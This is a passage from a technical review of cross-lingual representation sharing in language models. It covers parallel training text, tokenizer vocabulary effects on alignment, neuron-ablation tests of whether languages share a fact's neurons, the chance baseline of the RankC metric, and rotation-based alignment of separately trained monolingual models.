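They measured sharing in several ways because cosine similarity was unreliable. Even in an untrained model, translated sentences had a higher similarity than unrelated ones, perhaps because names and other tokens appear in both languages. Their main alternative was projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which finds combinations of coordinates in the English states that rise and fall together with combinations in the Finnish ones. This score peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers of all four models, far above the scores for shuffled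 pairs and for the untrained model. The score already rose in the middle layers after 5,000 training steps, or about 10 billion tokens, and the rise had no clear link to the amount of parallel text.

The number of neurons that hardly distinguished the two languages was also nearly the same, at 50,716 without parallel text and 50,696 with 5 per cent. Parallel text slightly reduced the number that responded mainly to Finnish, from 4,666 to 4,531.

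Parallel text did seem to speed up sharing early in training. Leino and Tiedemann used a vector to make the models continue English stories in Finnish, and compared how coherent these continuations were with ordinary Finnish ones. In the first 20,000 of about 95,000 steps, the loss of coherence was smallest in the model with 5 per cent parallel text and largest in the model with none, but the advantage did not last. They suggest that limited capacity may push a model to share representations even without parallel text, and that the ordinary web text may have contained some translations that their filters missed.

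The study did not test factual questions, but *PolyFact* did, after training two existing models on a further 235.5 million tokens of parallel text. In OLMo-2, agreement between languages on multiple-choice questions, measured by RankC, rose by 1.3 points, while accuracy on KLAR, where the model writes its own answer, fell from 24.6 to 17.1 per cent in seven languages. In Qwen-2.5-7B, both measures fell. The paper attributes the loss on KLAR to disrupted text generation, not to lost knowledge.

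### Changing the tokenizer

Parallel text barely changed how much the languages shared, so it could not show what more sharing would do. A fairer tokenizer does increase alignment. In *Alignment without Transfer* (November 2026), von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu trained 39 models, each with about 1 billion parameters and 16 layers. They trained 23 on one language and 16 on equal parts English and either German, French, Arabic or Chinese. The bilingual models were trained on 30 billion tokens.

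Every tokenizer had a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, which the researchers divided among 419, 20, five or two languages. They call the 419-language version "starved" because each language gets few tokens, so words break into many pieces. The "fair" version covers only the five languages in the study. With it, the same number of tokens covers 20 to 48 per cent more text, depending on the language.

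To measure alignment, they gave each bilingual model sentences in both of its languages and checked whether translations had the most similar hidden states. With $S_{ij}$ as the cosine similarity between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, the score for a layer is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(S_{ii} > \max_{j\neq i}\{S_{ij},S_{ji}\}\right)$$

The term after the sum is 1 if a sentence and its translation are closer to each other than either is to any other sentence, and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.9 means this holds for 90 per cent of the sentences. Unlike an average cosine, the score does not rise when all hidden states become more similar regardless of what the sentences mean.

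The fairer tokenizer raised alignment mainly in layers 0 to 8. The advantage appeared after 2 to 5 billion tokens and lasted until the end of training. Layers 9 to 15 were well aligned with either tokenizer, though alignment fell at the final layer, where the model prepares its output. Alignment generally rose during training, most of all between English and Arabic or Chinese.

For English and German, the first layer to reach a score of 0.9 was layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, layer 12 with the 20-language version, layer 11 with the five-language version and layer 10 with the two-language version. Chinese was an exception, as its alignment dropped from the five-language tokenizer to the two-language one. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that a fairly small set of characters covers most written Chinese, so extra vocabulary goes to longer combinations that help less.

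With the fair tokenizer, answers also became readable at earlier layers. In logit lens readings of "The capital of France is:" and its translations, "Paris" appeared earlier in all four partner languages. In a larger test, the models generally reached their final output about 0.2 to 2 layers sooner. This could help a model that otherwise runs out of layers before it finishes retrieving or converting an answer, but it could also just mean that the early layers have fewer word pieces to assemble.

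Better tokenizers also produce better models, and this general improvement might explain their greater alignment. The researchers therefore used 80 checkpoints to estimate the effect of vocabulary on alignment at equal model quality. About three quarters of the effect remained, so most of it does not come from general improvement.

### Do the languages use the same neurons for a fact?

A model could represent two languages similarly and still store its facts separately. Von Rad and colleagues tested this by ablating neurons, or setting them to zero. They chose facts that a bilingual model answered correctly in both languages and whose answers were spelled differently in each. For each fact, they identified the 100 MLP neurons that contributed most to the English answer and the 100 that contributed most to the answer in the other language.

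Suppose that the second language is German. The researchers zero the fact's German neurons and measure the drop in the log-probability of the correct German answer, $d_{\text{own}}$. They then zero its English neurons instead and measure the drop in the same German answer, $d_{\text{cross}}$. Some of these neurons support factual recall in general, so the researchers repeat both steps with neurons for a different fact and subtract the resulting drops, $b_{\text{own}}$ and $b_{\text{cross}}$. The causal ablation transfer rate is

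$$\text{CTR} = \frac{d_{\text{cross}} - b_{\text{cross}}}{d_{\text{own}} - b_{\text{own}}}$$

If the German neurons cause a drop of 7, the English ones cause a drop of 5.5, and both baselines are 4, the rate is (5.5 − 4)/(7 − 4), or 0.5. Half of the damage specific to this fact carries over. A rate of 0 would mean that the English neurons for this fact matter no more to the German answer than English neurons for another fact.

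Zeroing 100 random neurons lowered the log-probability by less than 0.02, while zeroing neurons for a different fact lowered it by 3 to 7. Without subtracting a baseline, much of the general machinery for answering questions would have counted as shared knowledge.

With the 419-language tokenizer, the rate was 0.51 for German, 0.34 for French and 0.10 for Arabic. With the two-language tokenizers, it was 0.61, 0.56 and 0.33. The rate for Chinese showed little systematic change. So the neurons for a fact are partly shared, and less so across scripts, even with a tokenizer made for just the two languages. Between half and two thirds of the effect on this rate remained after the researchers controlled for model quality.

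The rate can rise even when the other language's neurons don't matter more. In German, both kinds of damage became smaller with better tokenizers, and the rate rose because damage from German's own neurons shrank faster. Some of the shared neurons may also represent the answer rather than the fact. In a question about Europe's most populous country, neurons for "Germany" would affect the answer in both languages, even if the model had stored the fact twice. A baseline that uses a different fact with the same answer would separate neurons for the answer from neurons for the fact.

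### Why more sharing did not lower the loss

If sharing lets one language benefit from another, the bilingual models with better tokenizers should gain more from their second language. To test this, the researchers compared each bilingual model with a model trained only on the target language, after both had read the same number of tokens in that language. The measure is based on the loss $L$, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

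$$\text{transfer} = \frac{L_{\text{monolingual}} - L_{\text{bilingual}}}{L_{\text{monolingual}}}$$

A positive value means that the second language helped. The table gives the averages over the four language pairs, in per cent, after about 11 billion tokens in the target language:

| Languages covered by the tokenizer | Transfer from English | Transfer into English |
|---|---|---|
| 419 | −0.19 | −2.76 |
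| 20 | −0.69 | −3.08 |
| 5 | −0.68 | −2.43 |
| 2 | −0.65 | −2.29 |

Adding English to the training data helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese, whichever tokenizer the model used. Performance in English always fell. The differences between tokenizers were small and mostly within the margin of error, which for transfer from English was about half a percentage point either way, about as large as the average effect. The study therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one.

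The measure compares a monolingual and a bilingual model with the same tokenizer, so an improvement that lowers both losses by the same proportion does not change it. For example, if a better tokenizer lowers the monolingual loss from 1.00 to 0.90 and the bilingual loss from 1.01 to 0.909, both fall by 10 per cent and transfer stays at −1 per cent. The second language also takes up some of the bilingual model's limited capacity, which may outweigh the benefit of sharing.

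Alignment may also improve parts of the model that contribute little to the task. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, studied versions of XLM-R, a model that fills in masked words, after training them to align four pairs of languages. Better alignment scores did not reliably predict better results at labelling parts of speech or classifying sentences. The researchers compared the gradients of the two objectives, which point in the direction in which each objective's loss rises fastest. For a small training step of size $\eta$ that improves alignment, the change in the task's loss is approximately

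$$\Delta L_{\text{task}} \approx -\eta\,\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{align}}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}_{\text{task}}\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. They were often nearly at right angles, so the cosine was close to zero and a step towards alignment left the task almost unchanged. Von Rad and colleagues did not train their models on an alignment objective, so this is only a possible explanation for their result.

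The loss is a poor test of whether facts transfer because it averages over all tokens, and predicting most of them depends on grammar, style and common words. A model could retrieve many more English facts in Arabic without much change in its average loss. A better test would be to remove selected facts from the Arabic training text and check whether the fairer tokenizer helps the model learn them from English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* used a similar method in Persian.

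### Agreement after 2 billion tokens

Von Rad and colleagues also tracked RankC, which compares how a model ranks the same candidate answers in two languages. For English with German or French, RankC reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after only 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed, although accuracy improved substantially. For English with Arabic or Chinese, it rose by just 0.04 to 0.07 over the rest of training. Alignment kept developing throughout training, so by this measure most of it came after agreement.

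In OLMo-7B, the overlap of correct answers rose together with accuracy. Much of this apparent conflict comes from the measures. RankC gives credit for matching wrong answers, which the overlap ignores. As a model learns more facts, matching wrong answers can turn into matching right ones, as in this invented example with 100 questions:

| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both languages | 28 | 54 |
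| Right in only one language | 14 | 12 |
| Same wrong answer in both | 52 | 26 |
| Different wrong answers | 6 | 8 |
| Same top answer | 80% | 80% |
| Overlap of correct answers | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The overlap rises even though the model gives the same top answer in both languages as often as before. RankC would barely change, because most of its weight is on the top answer.

The number of candidates also raises RankC. The questions came from the PolyFact dataset, which gives four options for each. With four candidates, the weights for the four cut-offs are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and two random rankings share on average a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of their candidates at these cut-offs. Two unrelated rankings would therefore score about

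$$0.64 \times 0.25 + 0.24 \times 0.5 + 0.09 \times 0.75 + 0.03 \times 1 \approx 0.38$$

Chance alone can therefore account for about half of a score between 0.75 and 0.80. With the ten candidates that Qi and colleagues usually had, chance gives a score of only 0.16. For example, OLMo-2's RankC is 0.57 on PolyFact and 0.37 on a dataset with nearly ten candidates per question. Rescaling both scores so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1 gives 0.31 and 0.25, which removes most of the difference.

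Rescaling lowers the early agreement from 0.75–0.80 to 0.60–0.68, so chance does not explain all of it. Some of the rest may come from biases that require no knowledge of the fact. A model that favors the most common name among the options will rank them similarly in English and German, especially if a name such as "Berlin" has the same tokens in both. This would also explain why languages with the same script had such high agreement early on. The researchers excluded identically spelled answers when they ablated neurons, and computing RankC without those answers would show how much they contribute to the agreement.

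The studies also cover different periods of training. OLMo-7B's first checkpoint after training began came at about 4 billion tokens, so any rise before then would not have been seen. The bilingual models were trained for only as long as OLMo's first 7,000 or so steps. Their training data was split equally between the two languages, while OLMo's was mostly English. The tests also differed, because OLMo had to generate its answers rather than choose from options.

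Because of these differences, we can't say exactly how much of the conflict is due to the measures, but computing both measures on the same checkpoints would settle it. RankC can fall when accuracy rises, even within one model. In *PolyFact*, further training on the correct answers raised OLMo-2's accuracy by about 4 points while its RankC fell by 0.6.

### When separate representations block transfer

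The best evidence that a shared space matters for facts comes from *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, which trained models with about 2 million parameters on facts such as where and when an invented person was born. The two artificial languages shared no words except names and dates, so a model never had to recognise a foreign name or translate its answer. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether a model can access a fact in one language after learning it in the other.

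All the models eventually recalled more than 99 per cent of facts in the language in which they had learned them. In the other language, accuracy ranged from 40 to 100 per cent. Models that transferred poorly went through an early phase in which hidden states grouped by language instead of by meaning. The study measures this with a unification score, the ratio of the similarity between versions of a fact in different languages to the similarity between versions in the same language. Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language, and its early values predicted how well the finished model would do.

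The correlation alone does not establish a cause, because the researchers also varied how many facts appeared in both languages, and this share was closely related to transfer. They therefore also changed how strongly the language predicted the answer. In real text, Spanish documents mention Spanish cities more often, so a model that does not yet know a fact can use the language to make a better guess. When the researchers added new facts so that each answer was equally common in both languages, transfer improved, even though the number of facts appearing in both did not increase. Adding the same facts in a way that strengthened the link between language and answer made transfer worse.

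The composition of the training text can therefore determine whether facts transfer. It is less certain that the separate hidden states cause the failure, since a model that learns to guess from the language might develop both at once. One could test this by pushing the two languages' hidden states closer together at a checkpoint and seeing whether more facts transfer.

In OLMo, the facts the model never learned also moved closer to their English versions. The two results are compatible if a shared space is necessary for transfer but not sufficient. The artificial task removes the other obstacles, but a real model can have similar hidden states in the middle layers and still fail to recognise an Arabic name or write an Arabic answer.

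### Models that never trained together

If similar representations required joint training, models trained separately, each on text in one language, should not have them. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with small models from the Goldfish family. Each had 125 million parameters, its own vocabulary and about a gigabyte of training text in one language. English made up no more than 0.1 per cent of a sample of the other languages' training text.

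The coordinates of two such models have nothing to do with each other, but one set of states might be a rotated copy of the other. The researchers collected hidden states for about 5,000 translated sentences and used four fifths of them to find the rotation $W$ (which may include a reflection) that brought the first model's states $X$ as close as possible to the second model's states $Y$:

$$W^{\star} = \underset{W^{\top}W=I}{\arg\min}\;\|XW-Y\|^2$$

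The condition $W^{\top}W=I$ rules out stretching, so $W$ preserves all angles between states. After rotation, the closest state in the other model belonged to the right translation for 88.7 per cent of the remaining sentences, compared with 0.2 per cent without rotation.

They then tested the rotation on facts. In one kind of test, they give the German model "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist" ("The capital of France is") and replace its hidden states at "Frankreich" with rotated states from the English model for another country, such as Spain. The test succeeds if this raises the probability the German model gives to Madrid. With French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese as the target languages, the test succeeded for 66 to 85 per cent of 870 country pairs. The success rate was 76 to 98 per cent with states from the target model itself, and about 50 per cent with random states.

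Without the rotation, states from the English model did worse than random states. A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose the English model represents France as (1, 0) and Spain as (0, 1), while the German model uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A quarter turn maps both countries correctly. Without it, the English state for Spain is the same as the German state for France, so the patch strengthens the wrong capital.

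Zhou and colleagues describe the patches as flipping the model's prediction, but they count any rise in the probability of Madrid, even one from 1 to 2 per cent that leaves Paris as the answer. They also chose the starting layer for patching separately for each language, based partly on which worked best, so the percentages are somewhat inflated. In German, with a fixed starting layer, English states still did better than random ones on all seven relations tested, though the difference was clear only for the four with the most examples.

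The rotated states may also have contained more than the subject. The patch covered most layers, and by the later ones the English model could already have added the capital to the country's hidden state. The German model might therefore have received only Spain and retrieved Madrid from its own weights, or it might have received Madrid from the English model. Repeating the test with facts that only the English model has learned would distinguish these explanations.

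Models can thus arrange countries, or the content of sentences, in similar ways without joint training. This also changes what some earlier results mean. The correlation measure that Leino and Tiedemann used ignores linear transformations such as rotations, so a high score does not show that English and Finnish use the same space. The two languages could have similar structures in different parts of the model.

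But the researchers had to fit a rotation on translated sentences to align the monolingual models. A multilingual model has to learn an equivalent rotation itself or place both languages in the same coordinates from the start. Joint training may therefore matter more for letting a German question use what the model learned from English than for creating similar structures.
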